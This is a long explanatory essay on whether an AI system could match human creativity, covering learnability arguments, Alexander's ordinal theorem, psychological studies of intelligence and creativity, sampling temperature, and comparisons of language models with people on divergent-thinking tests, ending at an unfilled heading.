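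Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the program it produced on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it kept failing, you could conclude that none exists. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would therefore also solve Hirahara's quickly, which is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately.

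Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the flaw lies in how the proof treats D. In the description of the engineer's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. The proof therefore shows only that no feasible method can learn *every* such distribution, which researchers already knew. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. People's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy points out that the same reasoning would imply that no machine could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection on which neural networks succeeded years ago, or even to tell dark images from light ones. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) also treats the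 proof as flawed and cites Guerzhoy.

This objection defeats the proof, but as Guerzhoy says, it does not establish the opposite. Human behaviour could still be one of the distributions that are too hard to learn. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly reverse them, are easy to compute but hard to learn. Nobody has shown whether human behaviour contains anything similar.

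Two other points make the proof less relevant to creativity. First, language models already seem to meet the very low standard set for the engineer in many situations, since a sensible reply to a page of text is human-like behaviour and a random string of characters almost never is. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that intractability concerns what happens as situations grow, so success in simple cases is no evidence about complex ones. That is fair, but the theorem does not show whether the situations people actually face are already too complex. Second, Dr. Ingenia is trying to imitate people, but a machine could invent a better way to train neural networks without behaving much like a person.

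If learning to be creative is intractable, the data and computation needed for a given success rate should multiply each time the tasks get longer by some fixed amount, even when researchers change the learning method. One method reaching a plateau would be much weaker evidence of intractability.

### Inborn structure

Turing hoped that a child's brain contains little mechanism. If he was wrong, people may be creative because of something they are born with, and a machine without it could still learn most things as well as we do.

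A standard result in learning theory shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a learner has to choose among H hypotheses, one of which is correct, and picks any that fits all the examples it has seen. A hypothesis that is wrong in more than a fraction e of cases has a probability of at most (1 − e)ᵐ of fitting m random examples by luck, and this is never more than exp(−em). There are at most H such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives is at most H · exp(−em). If we set this equal to d, the risk of failure we will tolerate, and solve for m, we get a number of examples that is sufficient:

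m = (1/e)(ln H + ln(1/d))

Setting e and d to 0.05 requires the learner to have at least a 95% chance of finding a hypothesis that is right at least 95% of the time. If it starts with 2²⁰ hypotheses, about a million, then ln H is 13.86 and ln(1/d) is 3.00. Their sum is 16.86, and multiplying by 20 gives about 338 examples. If it starts with 2²⁰⁰ hypotheses, ln H is 138.63 and the same calculation gives about 2,833 examples. The learning rule and the standard of success are the same in both cases, but the second learner may need over eight times as much data because it began with weaker assumptions about what the answer could be.

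Strong assumptions help only if they are right. If the million hypotheses do not include the correct one, the guarantee no longer holds, and more data may never produce a good answer. The formula also gives only the number of examples needed, not the computation needed to find a hypothesis that fits them. A few thousand examples are easy to collect, but no computer could check 2²⁰⁰ hypotheses one by one in any practical amount of time, so a learner needs some structure that lets it ignore nearly all of them.

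People seem to have very good starting assumptions, at least by adulthood. According to *Introduction to ‘Cognitive artificial intelligence’*, they typically learn a new concept from as few as one example, while standard machine learning needs many. In one of the papers it introduces, the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton explains this partly by how specific the concepts are, since a very specific concept would rarely fit an example by accident, which makes a single match strong evidence for it.

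But a machine can acquire good assumptions from earlier learning, as people partly do, or its designers can build them in. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional neural networks, whose architecture suits natural images and makes the networks easier to train on photographs. Turing compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected the search to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

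If a machine learned unfamiliar games, languages and trades as quickly as people do, but its ideas remained less original than theirs however much relevant experience it got, that would be evidence that inborn structure is the obstacle. The evidence would be stronger if changing the machine's architecture closed the gap after more training had failed to.

### Experience that nobody wrote down

The third premise, that an AGI gets equivalent experience, is doubtful for a machine that learns mainly from text. Van Rooij and colleagues note that developers typically train on material scraped from the internet without its context, and don't know exactly which situation led to which behaviour. A published paper usually describes the experiment that worked and leaves out the failures that led to it. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words. For example, an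 experienced researcher may see that a training run is going wrong before being able to say why.

Guerzhoy makes a related point about long procedures that people carry out with pen and paper. These may be much easier to learn from data that include the intermediate steps than from data with only the question and the answer. The same is probably true of inventions, since a machine that reads only about the problem and the finished solution still has to work out how anyone got from one to the other.

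Turing thought that a machine's missing senses and limbs need not matter much. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller could touch things and had a teacher beside her, so her example doesn't show that text is enough.

A more promising reply is that a machine can get its own experience. An agent that runs experiments can learn from its failures, and software can record every step. AI research suits this unusually well because so many of its experiments run on computers. The agent also needs informative feedback. Turing observed that the amount of information a pupil gets from rewards and punishments alone can't exceed the number of them. A pass-or-fail test gives at most one bit, so singling out one of 2²⁰⁰ equally likely hypotheses takes at least 200 such tests. Error messages,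 measurements and a colleague's comments can each convey far more than one bit.

Developers could test how much the experience missing from published research matters. They could train one copy of a model on published research and another on the same research plus laboratory notebooks, abandoned drafts and recordings of meetings, then give both the same open problems. If the second copy had markedly better ideas, the missing experience would explain at least part of the gap between models and people. If the two did equally well and both still fell short of people, the cause would more likely be something else, or knowledge too tacit for even those records to capture.

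### Learning after deployment

Researchers keep learning for decades after university, so an AI system whose weights stay fixed after release could match a new graduate and then fall behind.

An agent with fixed weights can in principle still learn through the notes it keeps, as long as its weights make it good at writing and using them. Turing's learning machine also had rules that never changed, and it learned by acquiring other rules.

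In practice, notes are a poor substitute for some kinds of learning. You can write down the rules of chess and a list of openings, but it is hard to write down how a strong player sees at a glance that a position is bad. Players learn this over thousands of games, and the skill probably consists of many small adjustments that they could not describe. An agent that relies on notes also has to realise when it needs one and find the right one among many.

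Developers have two other options. They can update the weights while the system is in use, although new training can damage old skills. They can also train the next model on records of what the current one did, so that the series of models learns from experience even though no single model learns on the job. This may be slow, since the lessons only take effect in the next model, but every copy of that model then has them. Human researchers have no equivalent, because each new generation has to learn everything from birth.

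Researchers could test whether continued learning matters by giving people and agents a long series of problems in a field new to all of them, then comparing how much each improves between the first problem and the hundredth. If agents that keep notes but have fixed weights level off early, while people and agents whose weights change keep improving, then the lack of continued learning is holding the note-keeping agents back. Such a system could still count as AGI under a definition based on paid work, if it did enough jobs well without much further learning.

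### Curiosity and persistence

A system could be capable of original ideas and still not look for them. The physicist David Deutsch thinks this is the central problem. He regards objectives as ideas like any others, which people create and revise as they think. He concludes that developers cannot produce an AGI by choosing a testable objective and training a program to meet it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test for AGI proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Deutsch said human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, not mechanically turning them into actions.

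His main example is chess. He wrote in 2019 that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's 1948 design came from restricting them more narrowly to moves likely to win. An AGI could decide to play for the most interesting position, or invent another game. This describes chess programs fairly, but language models developed differently. They are trained on an enormous range of subjects, and the same model can discuss chess, play it or propose new rules for it.

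A fixed final goal also leaves a lot of room for originality. AlphaGo's only goal was to win, and it still changed experts' minds about which openings are sound. A system whose goal is to make the next model more accurate has to choose what to investigate, and it can take up and abandon many smaller goals. Deutsch's objection is stronger when nobody knows in advance what would count as an improvement.

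Deutsch's account of prehistory may be better evidence that an able learner can fail to create. He says that people with fully human mental potential lived for a very long time with almost no innovation, and he blames cultures that punished any departure from tradition until hardly anyone wanted to try something new. That explanation is speculative, but if it is even partly right, upbringing can suppress creativity almost completely in a mind capable of it. An AGI might be in the same position if its training rewarded only safe, familiar answers. It would then need different training, but it would not have to be a different kind of machine.

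Turing thought minds also differ in how far they develop an idea, and he compared them to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought an idea presented to most people leads on average to less than one further idea, while in a smallish proportion of people it can grow into a whole theory.

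If each idea leads on average to r others, and r is less than 1, then one idea produces an average of 1/(1 − r) ideas in total, counting itself. That is 2 ideas when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and 100 when r is 0.99. When r is above 1, the chain can continue indefinitely. So two minds that seem almost equally inventive at each step could differ enormously in how many ideas they eventually produce. Software can easily supply a crude kind of persistence by repeatedly prompting a model for more ideas, but this helps only if the later ideas develop the earlier ones instead of repeating them.

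Researchers could test a system for curiosity by giving it computing power and several months, but no assigned problem. Experts would then judge a mix of problems chosen by the system and by people, without knowing which were which. If the system did as well as people on assigned problems, but picked trivial ones for itself or soon stopped, it would lack the motivation to be creative on its own. People could still use it by supplying the problems.

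### Average and exceptional people

Turing gave no data for his claim that only a smallish proportion of minds are supercritical, but people clearly differ in what they make of the same experience. Millions of students have learned physics from better textbooks than Einstein had, and very few of them have changed physics. The second premise, that an AGI learns "as well as people do", is therefore ambiguous about which people it means. If an AGI learns as well as a typical person, the argument shows only that it can become as creative as a typical person, and AI progress depends heavily on people who are more creative than that.

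Deutsch's universality argument suggests that anyone who can create explanations could in principle reach any explanation Einstein could, given enough time, memory and interest. Even if this is true, a discovery that would take someone ten thousand years is out of their reach in practice.

The human average has no special significance for a machine. It reflects human biology and schooling, and an AI system's abilities can be far above it in one area and far below it in another. A system might therefore be average at learning in general and exceptional at research, or the reverse. If a system's originality levelled off near that of a typical researcher while more training, time and computing power kept improving its other abilities, we would have reason to think it was stuck at the average.

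### Alexander's theorem

I. J. Good expected machines to design better machines, which would then design even better ones. Alexander uses a theorem in logic to argue that this may be impossible, because under certain conditions a designer is always more intelligent than what it designs.

He measures intelligence with ordinals, numbers that continue past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and later by ω · 2, ω² and far larger ones. Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs. A program that stops without printing anything represents 0. A program that prints only programs for ordinals represents the smallest ordinal greater than all those ordinals. So a program that prints only the program for 0 represents 1, and a program that forever prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on represents ω.

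To get further up the scale, you have to notice the pattern in what you have been doing and step outside it. Alexander regards this as creative, and conjectures that each such step takes more intelligence than the one before. He therefore defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which the agent knows a program. The agents are highly idealised. They know only truths, draw every logical consequence of what they know, and have unlimited time to do it. A computer program could list everything they know.

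The theorem is that if A knows B's program, knows that everything B knows is true, and knows one basic fact about ordinals, then A is more intelligent than B. A can write a program P that runs B and prints every program that B knows to represent an ordinal. Since A knows that B is right about these, A knows that P prints only programs for ordinals. So A knows that P itself represents an ordinal, one greater than all those B knows about. It also follows that no infinite series of agents can exist in which each knows these things about the next, because a descending series of ordinals always ends.

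Alexander argues that a machine would know the program of any machine it designed, and would presumably design it to believe only mathematical truths. If so, the designer would always be the more intelligent of the two. He allows an exception if two machines each wrote part of a third machine's program and kept their part secret from the other, so that neither knew the whole program.

His conditions don't fit the way people build AI. Developers have a copy of the network's weights, but they cannot be sure that everything the network accepts is true, and language models make mistakes. If A doesn't know that B is right, A cannot be sure that P prints only programs for ordinals, and the proof fails.

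The measure is also very specialised. Alexander compares it to IQ and accepts that any formal measure of intelligence has limits. A machine could know of smaller ordinals than its designer does and still be better at chess, chemistry or designing neural networks.

The theorem also rules out a tie, since the designer must score higher than the machine. But the gap can be small, and on an ordinal scale an endless series of better and better machines can all score below the designer. More importantly, an AGI could be as good as its makers at inventing training methods without knowing of ordinals as large as theirs. Where the theorem's conditions hold, it is a problem for Good's chain, in which every machine has to surpass its own designer, but it is hardly an obstacle to a machine that only has to match people's creativity.

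## How intelligence and creativity are related in people

Psychologists have studied the relationship between intelligence and creativity since at least the early 1960s. Most find that more intelligent people tend to be more creative, but the correlation is modest and there are many exceptions. This supports the association claim in humans. How well the finding applies to machines depends on what the tests measure and why people's abilities vary together.

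### How psychologists measure intelligence and creativity

Intelligence tests include problems with words, numbers and shapes. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or *g*. According to a textbook chapter from Lumen Learning, more complex tests measure *g* better, whatever their content. An IQ score shows where someone stands relative to other people. The average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

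Laboratory studies usually measure creativity with a test of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In the most common test, the Alternate Uses Task, people name unusual uses for an everyday object. *Unravelling the tapestry* lists four qualities these tests can score: how many ideas someone has (fluency), how unusual they are (originality), how many approaches they cover (flexibility) and how detailed they are (elaboration).

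Originality is hard to score. Researchers used to count the answers that nobody else in the sample gave, but someone who gives thirty answers has more chances to give a unique one than someone who gives five. An answer that is unique among 50 people may be common among 5,000. Many researchers now ask judges to rate the answers instead, so the scores depend partly on the judges' tastes.

Divergent-thinking tests measure creative potential. To measure creative achievement, researchers use questionnaires about what people have made, or count patents and publications. A patented invention is supposed to be new compared with everything already known, so it comes closer to Boden's historical creativity than a list of uses for a brick does. But whether someone gets a patent also depends on whether their job leads to patents and their employer is willing to pay for them.

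### The size of the correlation

A correlation of 0 means two scores have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means either score exactly predicts the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for.

In 2005 the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and divergent thinking, which means that intelligence accounts for about 3% of the variation in divergent thinking. According to RIOT IQ (2026), a commercial IQ-testing site, her sample was 45,880 people in 21 studies. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people and estimated the correlation at 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.30.

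The increase does not mean that the relationship has become stronger. Both kinds of test are imprecise, and random error in either one makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. Gerwig and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A reliability of 1 means a test has no random error. Where a study did not report reliabilities, they assumed 0.78 for divergent thinking and 0.79 for intelligence. With these values, the divisor is 0.785, so an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes about 0.25. Without the correction, the correlation in studies from Kim's period was 0.19, close to her figure.

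The 849 correlations varied widely around the average, and only about 8% of that variation looked like sampling error. Part of the rest comes from how researchers score the tests. The correlation was 0.20 when they counted ideas and higher when they rated originality. It was highest when they also told people to be creative, reaching 0.31 to 0.37 under the most favourable conditions. Counting ideas is the poorer measure of creativity, so the link with intelligence is stronger when creativity is measured better.

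The setting matters too. When researchers presented the task as a game, usually with no time limit, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. Exam conditions may inflate the correlation, because people who are calm and practised in exams do well on both tests. Gerwig and colleagues also consider that games may weaken it, because people don't try as hard and their scores measure their ability less accurately. The existing studies cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because researchers have used "game-like" to mean different things.

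Modelling measurement error directly can raise the estimate much further. Gerwig and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study that did this by estimating the abilities underlying several tests, and it found a correlation of 0.63 between general intelligence and creative thinking. This is one study, compared with the 112 behind the 0.25 estimate, but it is a reason not to treat 0.25 as fixed.

Creative achievement outside the laboratory has a weaker link with intelligence. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, combined 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.16. The link was stronger for science than for the arts, which gives some support to the expectation that intelligent machines will be good at AI research. The low overall figure is not very surprising, since a career depends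 on money, health, luck and other people's opinions as well as on ability.

### What a correlation of 0.25 means for one person

If intelligence and creativity are both normally distributed and correlate at 0.25, someone with an IQ of 145, which is 3 standard deviations above average, has an expected creativity 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 standard deviations above average. Creativity still varies among people with that IQ, with a standard deviation √(1 − 0.25²) = 0.968 times that of the whole population. To be more than 2 standard deviations above average in creativity, this person has to exceed the expected level by more than 1.25, which is 1.25 / 0.968 = 1.29 of the smaller standard deviations. The chance of that is about 10%, compared with 2.3% for the whole population.

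So exceptional intelligence makes exceptional creativity about four times as likely, but nine out of ten exceptionally intelligent people still aren't exceptionally creative. Only about 1% would be as far above average in creativity as they are in intelligence.

The result depends heavily on which correlation we use:

| Correlation | Where the figure comes from | Expected creativity at an IQ of 145 | Chance of exceeding 2 |
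|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.16 | Karwowski and colleagues, creative achievement | 0.48 | 6% |
| 0.25 | Gerwig and colleagues, all studies | 0.75 | 10% |
| 0.37 | Gerwig and colleagues, top of their range | 1.11 | 17% |
| 0.63 | The brain-imaging study | 1.89 | 44% |

The first rows make the calculation look slightly more accurate than it is, because real achievement is far from normally distributed. Most people have no patents, and a few have dozens.

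Comparing an AGI to its makers on intelligence alone overlooks how much creativity varies among equally intelligent people. A researcher might be 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 2 above in creativity. Such people are probably common at AI laboratories, which hire partly for ideas. At a correlation of 0.25, a randomly chosen person with the same IQ has only a 10% chance of being at least as creative as the researcher. If machines resembled people in this respect, an AGI that matched its makers' intelligence would usually be less creative than they are.

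### Whether intelligence stops mattering above some level

According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps people to be creative only up to a certain level. Researchers often set the threshold at an IQ of 120, as *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* explains. If something similar were true of machines, making them more intelligent would soon stop making them more inventive, which would undermine Good's argument.

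The obvious test is to split a sample at an IQ of 120, an arbitrary cutoff, and compare the correlations between intelligence and creativity on either side. Kim did something similar with her collection of studies and found correlations of 0.235 below 120 and 0.201 above it, a difference that is not statistically significant. Gerwig and colleagues doubt that a meta-analysis can answer the question, because a sample with an average IQ of 125 includes many people below 120.

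Emanuel Jauk and colleagues (2013) used segmented regression, which lets the data determine where the threshold is, if there is one. The method fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint c:

- up to c, creativity = a + b · IQ
- above c, creativity = a + b · c + d · (IQ − c)

A computer finds the value of c that minimises the errors. The hypothesis predicts a positive first slope, b, and a second slope, d, of about zero. *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving* summarises the result as a threshold for creative potential but none for creative achievement, which kept rising with intelligence even at fairly high levels.

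Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, looked for IQ thresholds in 568 Chinese children aged 11 to 13 and found one at 109.2 for fluency and flexibility, and another at 116.8 for originality. Since the same children had different thresholds on different scores, the threshold may be a feature of the tests. Thinking of uses for a brick is not very hard, so perhaps extra intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point. That would also explain why achievement, which has no limit on its difficulty, has no threshold. But *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving* also mentions a study with the reverse pattern, in which fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) correlated with creativity in the high-IQ group but not in the average one.

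*A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* traces the hypothesis to a misreading of the older idea that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity. The two ideas make different predictions. If intelligence sets a ceiling on creativity, and people are spread evenly between zero and their own ceiling, then average creativity rises half as fast as the ceiling, in a straight line with no breakpoint. The spread widens as intelligence rises, because intelligent people include both the most creative people and some of the least creative.

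To test this idea, researchers check whether anyone combines low intelligence with high creativity. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* reports that earlier studies using this test supported the idea. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* adds that the idea would explain both the positive correlation and the many people with high IQs who never do anything creative. But an ordinary correlation would explain both too. With normal distributions and a correlation of 0.25, only about one person in 900 has an IQ below 85 and is also more than 2 standard deviations above average in creativity. A sample of 500 would more likely than not include nobody like that, even if low intelligence doesn't rule out high creativity. The idea is therefore plausible, but failing to find such people is only weak evidence for it.

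### The study of mathematically precocious youth

The best evidence against a threshold for achievement comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed very able American children since the 1970s. Researchers gave 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for people several years older, because tests for their own age would not have been hard enough to show differences within the top 1%. IQs in the top 1% range from about 137 to over 200, which *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes as over a third of the whole range of ability.

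They divided more than 2,300 of these children into four groups by score and compared what each group had achieved more than 25 years later. The highest-scoring quarter of the top 1% was much more likely than the lowest to have earned a doctorate, published a refereed scientific or literary work, or obtained a patent. Even the lowest quarter did far better than the general population, in which about 1% of people hold a patent.

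In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow sorted 1,586 people from the top 1% by their highest degree: bachelor's, master's or doctorate. Within each group, the proportion with a patent or scientific publication rose with the maths score at 13. This partly answers the objection that high scorers get into better universities, and that their universities account for their later achievements. Lubinski and Benbow say that similar findings hold after allowing for the calibre of the university.

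This is hard to reconcile with a threshold anywhere near 120, at least for achievement in science. It is also consistent with the low correlations in the meta-analyses, because a small correlation across the population can still produce large differences at the top. In the worked example, raising someone's IQ from 130 to 145 increases their chance of exceptional creativity from 6% to 10%.

But patents and publications are imperfect evidence of creativity. A refereed article can be competent but unoriginal, so the study probably measured productivity in part. Ability was also clearly not the only cause. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues followed 286 boys and 94 girls who had scored in the top 0.01%. By their mid-30s, according to Vanderbilt University's *SAT accurate predictor of future creativity and success for bright kids* (2006),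 17.8% of the men and 4.3% of the women had a patent. Both rates are well above the 1% for American adults, but more than four-fifths of the men had none. The fourfold gap between men and women who had passed the same cut-off must come largely from something other than overall ability, such as the fields they entered or their opportunities there.

Creative accomplishment is related to people's mix of abilities as well as their overall level. In a group of 563, those who later obtained patents had been stronger at spatial than verbal reasoning, and the reverse was true of those who published in the humanities and social sciences. Maths and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the differences in the kind of creative work people did, and adding a spatial test raised this to 18%. *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences* (Park, 2007) similarly found that,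 among 2,409 people, overall ability contributed to creative accomplishment and the balance between maths and verbal scores was related to the form it took.

### Openness and persistence

Psychologists connect creativity with openness to experience more often than with any other broad personality trait. Open people are curious and imaginative, and they like unfamiliar ideas. Openness might add to the effect of intelligence, or it might change how much use people make of their intelligence. For example, an intelligent person with no interest in unfamiliar ideas may be able to come up with them but never try. Shi and colleagues examined this second possibility in their sample of children.

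Suppose that openness has a correlation of 0.3 with creativity and, for simplicity, none with intelligence. Intelligence, with its correlation of 0.25, would then account for about 6% of the variation in creativity and openness for another 9%, leaving about 85% due to other things.

One of them is persistence. According to the Lumen Learning chapter, commitment varies greatly even among highly selected graduate students, and researchers who study exceptional performers agree more about the importance of commitment than about that of ability or interests.

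### What follows for machines

A high score on an intelligence test does not guarantee a high score on a creativity test, since the correlation between them is modest and many intelligent people have few original ideas. Human-level intelligence could still include some creativity, because a correlation measures how differences between people are related, not what they all share. For example, nearly everyone can walk and talk, though people who walk faster may not talk more. Similarly, everyone with ordinary intelligence might have some creativity, even if intelligence and creativity were uncorrelated.

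The human evidence suggests that a machine could match its makers' intelligence and still be less creative than they are. This is weak evidence about AGI, because we have no reason to think of an AGI as a random draw from the human population. People's abilities vary together, probably partly because genes, health and schooling each affect many abilities at once, whereas developers can improve one ability of a machine without the others. A pocket calculator, for example, is far better at arithmetic than any person but has no vocabulary, a combination that studies of people don't cover.

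Abilities can also vary together among machines, but for different reasons. The link Beaty and colleagues found between creativity and reasoning in language models might exist only because developers who spend more on a model tend to improve everything about it. In that case, the correlation could disappear if some developers spent their money on reasoning alone, or grow much stronger if they also trained for originality.

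Creativity tests may also measure something different in language models than in people. Asking a person to list unusual uses for a brick is informative because most people have never seen such a list and have to think of the uses. Researchers have given the same tests to language models, which may well have been trained on thousands of such lists.

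## How machines produce new ideas, and how new the ideas are

It helps to know how a language model produces a list of uses for a brick, whether or not it saw such lists in training, because each step suggests something that could go wrong and something developers could change.

### How a model chooses its words

Suppose a language model has to continue "You could use a brick as a". The network calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

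pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user can usually choose. After each random draw, the software adds the token to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end.

Suppose there are only three candidates: *doorstop* with a score of 3, *paperweight* with 2 and *metronome* with 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.48, so the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4%. At T = 2 the formula halves each score first, and the probabilities become 55%, 33% and 12%. At T = 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

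Doubling the temperature more than triples the chance of *metronome*, whether or not a brick would make a good one. The formula depends only on the scores, so it makes all the rare continuations more common, including the nonsensical ones. Longer sentences are also more likely to contain a mistake. If the same three scores came up at every step and the third token were always a mistake, a 20-token sentence would have a 49% chance of containing no mistakes at T = 1, but only a 7% chance at T = 2. Temperature can make a model's output more varied, but whether the rarer ideas are any good depends on the scores, which come from training.

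### Leaps that need planning

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue that the usual training, in which a network learns to predict text one token at a time, teaches one kind of creativity badly. Their example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first, because it connects shoes with spies. The researchers call this a leap of thought. The writer makes several random choices in advance, the choices have to fit together, and the text doesn't spell out how the writer made them. In training, the network predicts *sneakers* when it already has *shoes* and *spies* to go on, which is much easier than picking those two words with a punchline in mind.

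Nobody can be sure that a model hasn't seen a given real joke in training, so Nagarajan and colleagues built tiny artificial tasks. In one, each "parent" symbol has several "children". The network trains on triples made of two children followed by their shared parent, and then has to produce new triples. It never gets the family tree, so it has to infer from the triples which children belong to which parent. A harder task requires three symbols that are all linked to one another. Both tasks imitate what Boden calls combining. Two more tasks imitate exploring by requiring the network to write, in jumbled order, links that form a single circle or line.

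The score is the number of different outputs that obey the rule and do not appear in the training examples, divided by the total number of outputs. Suppose 70 of 100 outputs obey the rule, 30 of those are copies of training examples, and the other 40 include only 25 different ones. The score is then 25/100, or 0.25.

Nagarajan and colleagues tried two alternatives to next-token training. The first trains the network to predict a whole answer without seeing the answer's earlier tokens. It raised the scores of Gemma, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, on all four tasks and reduced copying. The second uses diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. These also did better than next-token training.

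They also got variety by putting a random string in front of every training example and a fresh one in front of each request. The model then produced varied and valid answers even with greedy decoding, doing about as well as with temperature, or sometimes better. They conjecture that the string lets the network settle on one leap at the start, whereas with temperature alone it has to allow for every possible leap each time it scores the next token.

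These experiments don't establish a limit on what next-token training can do. Nagarajan and colleagues say that it does work on their tasks, though poorly for the amount of data it uses, and that their new triples are a far simpler kind of novelty than people want in practice. They also expect triples with the parent first to be easier to learn. Reasoning in writing before answering changes the order of the work in much the same way, and may help a model avoid part of the problem, since it can note down *sneakers* and then compose the joke. Written reasoning helps less when the leap is hard to put into words.

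### Ten unrelated words

Most of the largest comparisons between models and people use the Divergent Association Task, because software can score it. Participants name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The software represents each noun as an embedding, a list of numbers calculated from the contexts in which the word occurs in a huge collection of text. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is near 1 for closely related words and near 0 for unrelated ones. The score is

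100 × the average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs of words

An average cosine of 0.2 gives a score of 80, which is typical for people. Many researchers count only the first seven valid words.

Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 with greedy decoding scored higher than 96% of people on a test that asks for a list of unrelated words. But greedy decoding produces practically the same list every time, so the score reflects essentially one list.

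In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025, using 500 lists from each model. Several models beat the average person, but none matched the average of the more creative half of people, let alone the top tenth. People's haikus and film synopses also brought together more distant ideas than GPT-4's did.

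The comparison with the top tenth is slightly unfair to the models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose these people by their scores on the same test, so the group includes some who were lucky that day. If people's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.75, the group's lead over the average person would shrink by a quarter on a second test. Luck doesn't raise the models' averages in this way, because nobody picked out their best lists.

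Newer models score higher. In Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues' *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 91.7, while humans averaged 78.4 with a standard deviation of 6.4. If human scores are normally distributed, GPT-5.4's average is higher than the scores of about 98% of people, and higher than the 89.6 average of the top tenth.

But human averages differ from sample to sample. The average was 77.0 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (2024). *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 80.9 for 26,585 people, with a standard deviation of 6.6. In a population like that, the top tenth would average 92.4, and GPT-5.4 would score just below that. Whether the best models have caught up with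 the most creative tenth of people on this test therefore depends on the sample.

Results for temperature also conflict. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4's score rose with temperature, reaching 85.6 at the highest setting, higher than 72% of people's scores. Chen and Ding found that raising the temperature helped other models but not GPT-4, and that it made their answers less stable. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026), Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle found that it raised scores in some families of models and lowered them in others.

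### Uses for a shoe and a fork

Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, used the Alternate Uses Task instead. They asked 81 psychology students for original uses of a shoe and a fork, and gave ChatGPT-4o the same instructions in 81 separate chats. Two raters scored all the answers for originality without knowing where they came from. The more creative half of the students averaged 2.11, ChatGPT-4o averaged 1.99, and the less creative half of the students averaged 1.97.

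Domanti and colleagues split the students by the same originality scores, so one half was bound to score higher than the other. ChatGPT-4o's scores are more informative. They were close to the average student's and hardly varied. Its chats averaged between 1.93 and 2.07, while individual students ranged from 1.57 to 2.44.

If we count only each participant's three most original ideas, the more creative half of the students averaged 2.59, ChatGPT-4o 2.25 and the less creative half 2.00. The more creative students scored highest even though the model had more ideas to choose from. It gave about 44 per chat, while the more creative students averaged 19 and the less creative students 12. However, the ratings were coarse. Every student in the less creative half scored exactly 2.00 for their best three ideas, which suggests that the raters gave most answers the same mark.

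### The same ideas again and again

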